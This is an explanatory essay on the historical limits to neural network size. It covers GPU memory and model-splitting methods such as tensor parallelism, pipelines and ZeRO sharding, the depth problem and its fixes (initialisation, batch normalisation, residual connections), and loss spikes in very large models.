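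Activation recomputation reduces activation memory by keeping the outputs of only some layers and recomputing the others during the backward pass. This requires a second forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic because a normal step takes as much computation as three forward passes. According to Rajbhandari and colleagues, GPT-2's activations then shrink to about 8 GB, but with the other 24 GB they fill the GPU's 32 GB and leave nothing for temporary buffers. In practice, they found that data parallelism ran out of memory on these GPUs above 1.4 billion parameters. Smaller batches free some memory but don't reduce the 24 GB.

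The V100's successor, the A100, has a version with 80 GB of memory. GPT-3's 2,800 GB would fill 35 of these, so a network of that size has to be divided up.

### Splitting a network across devices

Data parallelism does not raise the memory limit, because every device holds a full copy of the model. A thousand 32 GB GPUs train faster than one, but the largest model they can train is still 1.4 billion parameters. By 2021 there were three main ways around this limit, each with its own drawbacks.

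Tensor parallelism splits individual layers. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, worked out how to do this for a transformer with little communication. The feed-forward block of a transformer computes

Y = f(XA), and then Z = YB

where X holds the numbers for the tokens, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. With two GPUs, Megatron-LM cuts A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂. The first GPU computes Y₁ = f(XA₁) and the second computes Y₂ = f(XA₂), and neither needs anything from the other. Megatron-LM cuts B into a top half B₁ and a bottom half B₂, so each GPU can carry straight on with its own half of Y. The final result is Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂, and the GPUs have to communicate only once, to add their two parts together.

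The direction of the first cut matters because cutting A into top and bottom halves would give each GPU only part of every sum. The GPUs would then have to add the parts before applying f, since f(a + b) is generally different from f(a) + f(b). The attention block, where the transformer compares tokens with one another, is easier to divide because it consists of several independent "heads", and Megatron-LM gives some to each GPU. Each layer then needs two exchanges between GPUs in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Unlike AlexNet's split, this one leaves the network's calculations unchanged.

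Shoeybi and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single 32 GB V100, and an 8.3-billion-parameter model with every layer split across eight GPUs. They ran 64 copies of the larger model in parallel on 512 GPUs, and each GPU worked at 76 per cent of the speed of the single one. But GPUs that share a model this way must exchange data at every layer, so they need very fast links, and in 2019 those links mostly connected only GPUs within the same server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used this method to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5 per cent of its peak speed.

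Pipeline parallelism gives each device a block of consecutive layers. A naive version wastes most of the hardware because each device has to wait for the previous one's output, so only one works at a time. GPipe, a system by Huang and colleagues, splits each batch into microbatches. The first device processes microbatch 1, passes its output on and starts on microbatch 2 while the second device works on microbatch 1. Once all the microbatches have gone forward, they go backward in the same way. The devices add up the gradients and change the parameters once, at the end of the batch, so the update is the same as on one device.

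Devices still wait at the start and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and empties. With K devices and M microbatches, each device is idle for (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time. For 8 devices, that is 47 per cent with 8 microbatches and 18 per cent with 32. In tests on a transformer, going from two devices to eight made training 3.5 times faster with 32 microbatches, but only 1.3 times faster with an undivided batch.

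On 8 GB accelerators, GPipe's use of recomputation alone raised the limit for AmoebaNet from 82 million to 318 million parameters, and splitting the network over eight devices raised it to 1.8 billion. On Google's TPU chips, with 16 GB per core, the largest transformer that fit went from 282 million parameters on one core to 83.9 billion on 128. These tests measured only what would fit in memory, and the largest network the team trained to completion had 6 billion parameters. GPipe also required every layer to fit on one device, so adding devices allowed deeper networks but did not raise the limit on how wide a layer could be.

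Pipelines need far less communication than tensor parallelism because devices exchange data only between consecutive blocks of layers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for both. For a block of ten layers, splitting each layer across eight devices moves about 35 times as much data per device as passing the block's results down a pipeline. A pipeline can therefore run over the slower links between servers.

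The third method, sharding, removes the duplication from data parallelism. Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed that a thousand GPUs running data parallelism store the same optimiser state a thousand times. Their system, ZeRO, removes the copies in three stages.

In the first, each GPU keeps the optimiser state for only its own share of the parameters, updates that share and sends the new values to the others. In the second, the GPUs send each gradient only to the GPU that will use it, and delete their own copies. In the third, no GPU stores the whole network. The GPUs send one another the pieces of a layer just before it runs, and discard the pieces they received straight afterwards. The memory needed for N parameters and d GPUs changes as follows.

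| What each GPU stores only a share of | Bytes per GPU | 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs | Largest network on 64 GPUs with 32 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary data parallelism) | 16N | 120 GB | 2 billion |
| Optimiser state | 4N + 12N/d | 31.4 GB | 7.6 billion |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 2N + 14N/d | 16.6 GB | 14.4 billion |
| Optimiser state, gradients and parameters | 16N/d | 1.9 GB | 128 billion |

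The last column excludes activations. The first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, in which each GPU sends about 2N numbers per step. The third needs 3N, because the GPUs must send the parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and the gradients once.

With all three stages, the memory limit depends only on the number of GPUs. A trillion parameters need 16,000 GB, or just under 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. But Rajbhandari and colleagues aimed their first version at about 100 billion parameters, because they estimated that training a trillion on 2019 hardware could take more than a year. By their account, computing time would become the obstacle once memory no longer was.

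In 2021 Rajbhandari and colleagues went further and moved data out of the GPUs, into the server's main memory and onto its solid-state disks. On one server with 16 V100s, plain data parallelism could handle at most 1.4 billion parameters. Sharding the gradients and optimiser state and moving them to main memory allowed 13 billion, moving the parameters there too allowed almost 100 billion, and adding the disks allowed a trillion. But these figures show only that training steps would run. At 40 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, roughly the speed the team measured on smaller models, training a trillion parameters on 450 billion tokens would take that server more than 130 years. The team was thinking of fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, which takes far less computation.

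### Where the limit fell in 2021, and where it falls now

Measurements from around 2020 agree fairly well. The largest model that one GPU could train had between one and two billion parameters. For a single server, Rajbhandari and colleagues give 16 to 20 billion with sixteen V100s, and Narayanan and colleagues give 20 billion with eight A100s.

Language models published in 2019 fit this pattern. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was close to the most that one GPU could hold. Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion, and T5, with 11 billion, both used model parallelism. This is the best evidence that memory shaped the size of models. But GPT-3 came out the next year with almost nine times as many parameters as one server could train, and no new GPU had made that possible. The 20-billion-parameter limit applied to people who had only one server or lacked the software to use several.

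Narayanan and colleagues showed that device memory hardly limited model size once software could split a model across GPUs. They combined tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism across servers, and data parallelism, and measured the speed of ten models of increasing size on A100s. Six are shown here.

| Parameters | GPUs holding one copy | GPUs in total | Share of peak speed |
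|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1 | 32 | 44% |
| 18.4 billion | 8 | 256 | 43% |
| 39.1 billion | 16 | 512 | 44% |
| 145.6 billion | 64 | 1,536 | 47% |
| 529.6 billion | 280 | 2,520 | 52% |
| 1,008 billion | 512 | 3,072 | 52% |

Going from one server to two did not reduce speed, and the largest models ran most efficiently because large matrices use more of a GPU's capacity than small ones. A poor choice of combination could halve the speed, but a team had to do the engineering work of getting it right only once, when it first went beyond a single server.

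Sharding alone was slower in the same tests. On 384 GPUs, ZeRO's third stage trained a model of GPT-3's size nearly as fast as the combined method. On 1,536 GPUs, with the same batch size, ZeRO would have needed 74 days to train on 300 billion tokens, compared with 23 for the combined method. Several of the people who ran this comparison had built the faster system, and they tested ZeRO without tensor parallelism, although the two can be used together.

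Training time was another reason to use so many GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 would take 288 years on a single V100, even if the model could fit in its memory, and 34 days on 1,024 A100s. A developer who wants to finish within months therefore needs hundreds of GPUs anyway, and their combined memory is enough to train the model.

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, which went on sale in 2025, has 288 GB of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 18 billion parameters if activations take up no memory. The 2019 experiments reached about 65 per cent of the theoretical maximum on one GPU, which would now be about 12 billion. A server with eight of these GPUs could hold 144 billion in theory. The older servers reached between 46 and 63 per cent of their maximum, which suggests a practical limit of 65 to 90 billion. Developers now use various number formats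 and optimisers, so these figures are mainly useful for comparison with 2021. Both limits have risen three- to tenfold since then.

The boundary of a single server matters less than it did in 2021, when the fast links between GPUs stopped there. Nvidia now sells racks in which such links connect 72 GPUs, with about 20,700 GB of memory in total. By the same calculation, one rack could train a model with 600 to 800 billion parameters without using the slower network outside it.

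Even so, larger GPU memory explains only a small part of the growth in parameter counts since AlexNet. Memory per GPU has risen 96-fold, from 3 to 288 GB, while the largest open model, Kimi K3, has 46,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet. Splitting networks over more devices accounts for the rest. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 would need about 45,000 GB, the combined memory of 156 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

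### Billion-parameter networks in 2012 and 2013

A few very large networks from AlexNet's time far exceeded the memory limit of one device but did not get better results. If memory was what kept networks small, networks of that size should have been out of reach until tensor parallelism, pipelines and sharding arrived at the end of the decade, and anyone who got past the limit early should have had better results.

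In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Google's DistBelief software spread each copy of the network over 169 machines and ran several copies at once. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each image, and the team then checked whether any single neuron responded to a particular kind of object. The best neuron for faces distinguished them from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face".

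The team then added a classifier, trained the whole network further on labelled ImageNet photographs, and reached 15.8 per cent accuracy on about 22,000 categories. The best earlier result was 9.3 per cent. The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it started from random weights, without the YouTube stage.

Dean and colleagues, who describe DistBelief, used it to train a network with 1.7 billion parameters on 16 million ImageNet photographs in 21,000 categories. The network's accuracy was over 15 per cent. Splitting one copy of the network across 81 machines made training more than 12 times as fast as on one machine, so each machine did only about 15 per cent of the work it could have done alone. This wasted computing capacity, but the network fitted in the machines' memory and could be trained.

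A year later Coates and colleagues did much the same with far less equipment: 16 servers, each with four 4 GB gaming GPUs, connected by InfiniBand. Three servers could train a network with a billion parameters in a couple of days. All 16 trained one with 11.2 billion. Of the language models in the table above, only T5 was about that large before GPT-3 surpassed it. Each step on a batch of 96 images took less than 0.6 seconds, so a pass through 10 million images took about 17 hours. Two passes for each of the two slowest parts of the network came to roughly three days.

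The larger network did worse than a 1.8-billion-parameter network from the same system when Coates and colleagues compared the two using the best single neuron for each kind of object.

| Object | Random guessing | Best neuron, 1.8 billion parameters | Best neuron, 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

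More tuning helped slightly. The team found no combination of algorithm and architecture that did much better, and it concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

These networks differed from AlexNet in ways that made them easier to fit in memory but limited the benefit of their size. They were locally connected, meaning that each neuron took its input from a small patch of the layer below, as in a convolutional layer, but neurons at different positions did not share weights. This greatly increases the parameter count. AlexNet's first layer applies the same 34,944 parameters at 3,025 positions, and with separate weights at each position it would have 106 million. If all five of its convolutional layers worked this way, AlexNet would have about 725 million parameters instead of 61 million but would do the same amount of arithmetic. The 1.8-billion-parameter network did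 only about two and a half times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

Local connections also make a network easy to split. Coates and colleagues gave each GPU one region of the image, and neighbouring GPUs had to exchange only the values near their shared borders. A fully connected network has no such regions. Dean and colleagues found that a fully connected speech recognition network with just 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one, and that adding more machines slowed it down. A defender of the memory view can fairly reply that the early giant networks avoided the problem that mattered for other networks, but then the speed of the links between devices becomes an obstacle as much as the memory on them.

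The networks were also trained differently. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained all eight layers of AlexNet together, with the single goal of naming the object correctly. Coates and colleagues trained their network in three stages, finishing each before starting the one above it, and trained each stage only to reconstruct its own input. This saves memory because the GPUs need gradients for only one stage at a time, but it doesn't train the lower layers to be useful to the higher ones. Le and colleagues trained their three stages together, but the goal was still reconstruction, summed over the three stages. When Coates and colleagues adjusted their whole network jointly, it reconstructed better but was no better at picking out objects.

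The comparison between 1.8 and 11.2 billion parameters is weak evidence about size in general. It covered only one network of each size, the two had different filter sizes, and each was judged by its best neuron out of a great many, which is an odd measure of a network. The larger network may have needed more data, more passes through the data, or a different training goal. But the experiment does separate being able to train a larger network from benefiting from its size, which the memory view tends to conflate. In 2013 a university group could fit and train 11 billion parameters on 64 gaming GPUs, but it found no measurable benefit from the extra nine billion.

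A comparison with AlexNet supports the same conclusion. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with an extra convolutional layer on the 2009 edition of ImageNet, which has about 10,000 categories. Le and colleagues tested their billion-parameter network on the same edition, though with a different split between training and test images. The billion-parameter network classified 19.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 32.6 per cent for the enlarged AlexNet, which had about 100 million parameters.

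## The view that depth, not size, made training hard

Some networks failed to train even though they fitted easily in memory. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio trained fully connected networks to recognise triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in 32 × 32 pixel images. The networks had up to five hidden layers (layers before the output layer) of 1,000 units each. In the networks with four and five hidden layers, the last hidden layer soon stopped passing on useful signals. It took a long time to recover in the four-layer network and never recovered in the five-layer one, which had about 5 million parameters, a twelfth as many as AlexNet.

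If depth, not size, made training hard, deep networks should fail to train even when they have few parameters, and shallow networks should train even when they are very large.

### How gradients vanish and explode

The units in the failed network applied a sigmoid function, an older alternative to AlexNet's rule of replacing negative numbers with zero:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

This function squeezes any number s into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.25 at s = 0 and smaller everywhere else. In the backward pass, the program multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer, so ten layers multiply it by at most 0.25¹⁰, shrinking it at least about a million-fold. The gradient shrinks much more when s is far from zero. At s = 5 the slope is 0.0066, so a single layer shrinks the gradient 150-fold. A unit in this flat part of the curve is called "saturated".

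The weights matter too. Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, gives the full backward step through a layer, which in simpler notation is

g_in = Wᵀ (σ′(s) ⊙ g_out)

where g_out is the gradient arriving from the layer above, σ′(s) holds the slopes, ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit, and W holds the weights. Large weights can make up for small slopes, but weights that are too large make the gradient explode, growing at every layer instead of shrinking.

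Glorot and Bengio suggested why their sigmoid networks got stuck. At first the lower layers are random and their outputs carry little information about the right answer, so training reduces the influence of the last hidden layer by pushing its outputs towards zero. A sigmoid unit with an output near zero is saturated, so hardly any gradient gets through to the lower layers, and they stay close to random. Networks that used the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, did not get stuck in this way.

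AlexNet's rule avoids the problem in another way. Its slope is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so an active unit passes the gradient on unchanged. Any shrinkage or growth then comes mainly from the weights.

### Choosing the starting weights

The right size for the starting weights follows from a short calculation. Suppose a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the weights are random, independent of one another and of the inputs, and zero on average. The variance of y, which measures how widely its values spread, is then

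Var(y) = n · Var(w) · E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. If the inputs are also zero on average, E[x²] equals Var(x), and each layer multiplies the variance by n · Var(w). After L layers the factor is (n · Var(w))ᴸ. Signals keep their size in a deep network only if

n · Var(w) = 1

The same reasoning applies to gradients in the backward pass, except that n is then the number of outputs. A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs cannot satisfy both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise, Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out).

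Researchers had commonly drawn each weight uniformly at random from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The variance of such a weight is 1/(3n), so every layer cut the variance of the signal to a third. Over ten layers, the typical size of a signal fell to 1/243 of its original value.

Glorot and Bengio assumed that the function between layers is roughly a straight line near zero. AlexNet's rule is not, because it wipes out the negative half of the values and so halves the average square. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, corrected for this:

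½ · n · Var(w) = 1

The weights therefore need a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of √(2/n). Without the correction, signals shrink by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. In the team's tests, a 22-layer network learned under either rule but started sooner under the new one. A 30-layer network learned only under the new rule.

But the 30-layer network was less accurate than the 14-layer network that the team had extended to make it. Its top prediction was wrong for 38.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 33.8 per cent for the 14-layer network. Good starting weights allowed a very deep network to learn, but some other problem still limited its accuracy.

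### How the VGG team trained in stages

Simonyan and Zisserman had run into the problem a year earlier while developing VGG-16. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) compared networks with 11 to 19 layers. The researchers could train the 11-layer network from random weights but were wary of doing the same with the deeper ones, because poor initial weights can stall learning in a deep network. So they copied the first four convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers from the trained 11-layer network into each deeper one, and gave random weights only to the layers in between. The copied layers kept training at the full learning rate.

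Size cannot explain why the deeper networks needed this help, because the 19-layer network had only 8 per cent more parameters than the 11-layer one (144 million compared with 133 million).

Kaiming He and colleagues blamed the difficulty on the starting weights. For a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, their rule gives standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059, depending on the width of the layer. If every layer uses 0.01 instead, the gradient that reaches the second layer is about 17,000 times too small. Simonyan and Zisserman, however, give 0.01 as the variance. That would mean a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gradient would have been about 59,000 times too large, so the choice was poor on either reading. After submitting their paper, Simonyan and Zisserman found that they could skip the staged training if they used Glorot and Bengio's rule.

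### Batch normalisation

Well-chosen starting weights give signals the right size only at the beginning, because training then changes the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a way to correct the size at every step. For each unit, the program takes the values x that the unit produces for all the examples in the batch, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It then replaces each value:

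x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β

The first formula gives the values a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. γ and β are extra learned parameters that let the network return to the original scale if that works better. After training, the program uses fixed values of μ and σ², so the answer for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch. If all the weights of a layer double, μ and σ also double and y stays the same, so errors of scale no longer build up from layer to layer. Ioffe and Szegedy added the method to a leading ImageNet classifier and matched its accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

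Researchers agree that batch normalisation works but disagree about why. Ioffe and Szegedy credited it with reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of later layers' inputs whenever the earlier layers change. Later layers have to readjust each time, so Ioffe and Szegedy thought that steadier inputs would speed up learning.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps training because it steadies the distribution of each layer's inputs. They trained one VGG network without batch normalisation, a second with it, and a third with it plus random noise after every normalised layer. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, which made the third network's layer inputs even less steady than the first's. The third network still trained almost as well as the second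 and much better than the first. When the team added the same noise to the first network, it did not train at all.

Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Other ways of rescaling the values smoothed the loss to a similar degree. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes that the method helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a unit's weights separately. The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, but it does not show which of the newer ones is right.

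### Deeper networks with higher training error

With better starting weights and batch normalisation, networks with dozens of layers began to learn. He, Zhang and colleagues, who had corrected the starting weights, then found that adding layers could still make a network worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), they trained "plain" networks, which simply stack one layer on another, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The networks had 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers but otherwise had the same design, with narrow layers of 16 to 64 filters.

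The 56-layer network made more errors than the 20-layer one on both the test photographs and the training photographs. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing. On ImageNet, the error of a plain network rose from 27.9 per cent with 18 layers to 28.5 per cent with 34. The difference is small, but the 34-layer network also had a higher training error throughout training.

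Overfitting cannot explain the deeper network's higher training error, because an overfitted network does well on its training examples. The deeper network also had enough capacity to match the shallower one. Copying the 18-layer network and adding extra layers that pass their input through unchanged would give a 34-layer network that does exactly as well. A solution at least that good therefore exists, but training failed to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

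The ResNet team doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame. All these networks used batch normalisation, which keeps the forward signals from dying out, and the team checked that the gradients were a healthy size. Training for three times as many steps did not help. The 34-layer plain network was nearly as accurate as VGG-16, which suggests that training was working to some extent. The team guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

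Later theory complicates their argument. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) analysed very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and found that batch normalisation itself makes gradients explode as depth increases, whatever the starting variance. The gradients even out after one training step, which is enough to make shallower networks trainable but not very deep ones. He and colleagues reported no figures for their gradients, and their networks were narrow and convolutional, so it is hard to know whether the theory applies to those networks.

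### What a residual connection changes

He and colleagues' remedy was to carry the input of each pair of layers around the pair and add it to the output. If F stands for what the two layers compute, a plain pair produces y = F(x), and a residual pair produces

y = F(x) + x

Suppose the best a pair of layers can do is leave its input unchanged. Training a plain pair to do this means finding weights that reproduce x exactly, despite the nonlinear step between the two layers, whereas training a residual pair only means pushing the weights towards zero, so that F(x) becomes zero and y = x. Leaving the input unchanged is rarely the best solution, but He and colleagues expected that useful layers would often change it only slightly, and that small changes are easier to learn as additions. Their measurements fit this, since layers in residual networks generally had smaller outputs than layers in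 plain ones, and the outputs were smaller still in deeper residual networks.

Adding x also changes the backward pass. The slope of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1, and the 1 gives the gradient a direct route past every pair. If each signal is a single number and F′ is 0.1 throughout, ten plain pairs multiply the gradient by 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, while ten residual pairs multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. But a hundred residual pairs would multiply it by almost 14,000, so very deep residual networks still need something, such as normalisation, to limit growth.

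The connection adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic. Where a layer is wider than the one before, the program pads the earlier layer's output with zeros. He and colleagues could therefore compare plain and residual networks of the same depth, width and parameter count. On ImageNet, residual connections made almost no difference with 18 layers, but with 34 layers they cut the error from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent. Adding layers to the residual networks improved their results, and on CIFAR-10 it did so up to at least 110 layers.

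| Layers | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The figure for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61 per cent.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simplified networks, with ten runs of each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times higher in plain networks and 1.5 times higher in residual ones. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, since the 44-layer plain network trained successfully only at a tenth of the rate used for the others and got no extra training time.

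### Depth and parameter count as separate causes

The two 110-layer networks are the clearest evidence that depth can make even a small network hard to train. Both had 1.7 million parameters, but one had an error above 60 per cent and the other 6.4 per cent. The 56-layer plain network had only 0.85 million parameters and trained worse than one with a third as many. VGG-16, with 138 million, trained successfully once its starting weights were right. That comparison is looser because VGG-16 was trained on different images and had much wider layers, but parameter count could explain these results only if smaller networks were harder to train.

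Even when deeper networks trained successfully, they were more sensitive to the learning rate. The 110-layer residual network was slow to start at the rate of 0.1 that worked for the shallower ones, so the team first trained it at 0.01 for about 400 steps. In later experiments on transformers, sensitivity to the learning rate rose faster with depth than with width.

The 1,202-layer network, the largest in the series, reached a training error below 0.1 per cent, so depth no longer prevented training. But it did worse on the test photographs than the 110-layer network, which had a similar training error. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting by a network they thought had too many parameters for its data, nearly 400 for every training photograph. They had not used dropout or any other strong measure against overfitting, and they did not test whether such measures would have removed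 the difference.

Careful choice of starting weights also made very deep networks trainable. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, without residual connections or batch normalisation. They used the hyperbolic tangent and chose the starting weights under a stricter condition than Glorot and Bengio's variance rule. That rule preserves the size of a signal on average, but a layer can still stretch some directions and shrink others. If every layer stretches one direction by 10 per cent and shrinks another by 10 per cent, the first is about 23,000 times larger than the second after 50 layers. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by starting with orthogonal weights, which preserve size in every direction.

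This result also suggests a gap in the argument that vanishing gradients did not cause the difficulty. Kaiming He and colleagues checked the overall size of the gradients, but a gradient can have a healthy overall size and still have lost most of its information, because only a few directions survived. Their plain networks may therefore have suffered from a subtler form of vanishing gradients, though nobody has shown this for those networks.

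### Networks with a thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Depth remained an obstacle for longer in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its actions in an environment. Networks for such tasks typically have two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more had helped little or made results worse. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks of up to 1,024 layers using residual connections and layer normalisation, which is similar to batch normalisation but works on one example at a time.

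Their simulated robots had to reach target positions without demonstrations or a hand-designed score. One network, the actor, chose the movements. Two others, together called the critic, learned to predict which positions a movement would eventually lead to. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved results two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. Much of the improvement came abruptly at particular depths. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

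Extra width helped less than extra depth. A network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 2,048 units in all three environments where the team compared them, even though its layers hold about half a million weights and the wider network's hold about 17 million.

With 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so the team limited the actor to 512 layers and used the full depth only in the critic. The benefit of depth also depended on the training method. Standard algorithms that learn by predicting future rewards gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and some did worse. Depth also helped little when the networks learned from a fixed set of recordings. Extra layers were useful only when the data was varied enough to learn from. In one test, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same experience, which a third network had collected. The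 deep network did much better than the shallow one if the collector was also deep, but both did badly if the collector was shallow and had explored little.

### Why depth does not explain the later growth

The timing is strong evidence that depth was not the main limit on size. By the end of 2015, researchers had better starting weights, batch normalisation and residual connections, and could train networks with over a thousand layers. If depth had been holding parameter counts down, the counts should have risen quickly from 2016, but they stayed roughly flat until 2018.

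Transformers have had residual connections and layer normalisation since Google researchers introduced them in 2017, so the language models that later grew so large had these aids to training deep networks from the beginning. They also grew mainly in width. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only twice as many layers, 96 in all. Its layers are nearly eight times wider, which accounts for a factor of 59 because the number of weights in a layer rises with the square of the width. Each transformer layer contains several weight matrices in a row, so GPT-3 is deeper than a plain 96-layer network, but still not as deep as the 1,202-layer network of 2015.

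A defender of the depth view can plausibly reply that large transformers would probably not have trained at all without residual connections, which would make solving the depth problem a precondition for the growth after 2018. But this does not explain why developers still had trouble training models with many billions of parameters, which already had these connections. Stacking many layers also became unstable again when DeepSeek changed these connections in DeepSeek-V4, so the depth problem was not permanently solved.

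## The view that very large networks become unstable

The training loss of Google's PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, fell steadily except for dozens of sudden spikes. After each spike, the team restarted training from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not recur.

The team later trained the model on the skipped batches and saw no spike, so bad text alone doesn't explain the spikes. As Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, the cause must have been a combination of a particular batch and the state of the model when it reached that batch. Their group at Meta trained four language models to try to reproduce the spikes.

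| Parameters | Layers | Width | Examples per batch | Learning rate | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 0.0001 | no explosive divergence |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.0001 | no explosive divergence |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00006 | moderate instability |
| 546 billion | 108 | 20,480 | 65,536 | 0.00002 | prominent spikes |

Meta's chips, code and data differed from Google's, so the spikes were not specific to Google's system. In the largest run, the loss usually recovered by itself within about a dozen steps. When it did not, the team skipped batches. Spikes became more frequent as training went on, and skipping batches worked well only in the earlier part.

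Another Meta team had already trained OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, and published its logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit, and early in training they lowered that limit from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but the loss soon stopped improving and they switched back.

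Hardware failures caused much of the disruption to OPT-175B's training. Over two months, they led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines. The job was running for between 51.7 and 58.9 per cent of the time, according to *opt 175b*, a page of notes that draws on the logbook. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor guide to how unstable the learning itself was.

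Vision models became unstable at much smaller sizes. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) enlarged a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of small patches. The previous largest dense model of this kind had about 4 billion parameters. At around 8 billion, the standard recipe failed. The loss fell normally at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) reports instability in large vision models during scaling to 3 billion parameters. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) started language models from unusually small weights and found that spikes worsened as the models grew. At 2.4 billion parameters, they needed extra normalisation and less extreme starting weights.

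If there is a size at which training becomes unstable, it differs by more than a factor of ten between kinds of model. The failures also differ in speed. The vision transformer's loss climbed steadily and did not recover, while PaLM's jumped suddenly. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat slow divergence and fast spikes as separate problems, and trace slow divergence to two kinds of logit, the raw scores that a network converts into weights or probabilities. The leading explanations of fast spikes involve the optimiser.

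### Growing attention logits

In the attention block of a transformer, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k. The attention logit between tokens i and j, and the weight that token i gives to token j, are

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, and aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ)

where d is the length of the vectors. The second formula is called the softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. They get 73 and 27 per cent of the weight. If both logits become ten times larger, the first token gets 99.995 per cent.

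In the 8-billion-parameter vision transformer, the logits passed 50,000. At that level, a 0.1% difference between two logits is 50, and the lower one gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². Each token then takes in information from practically only one other token.

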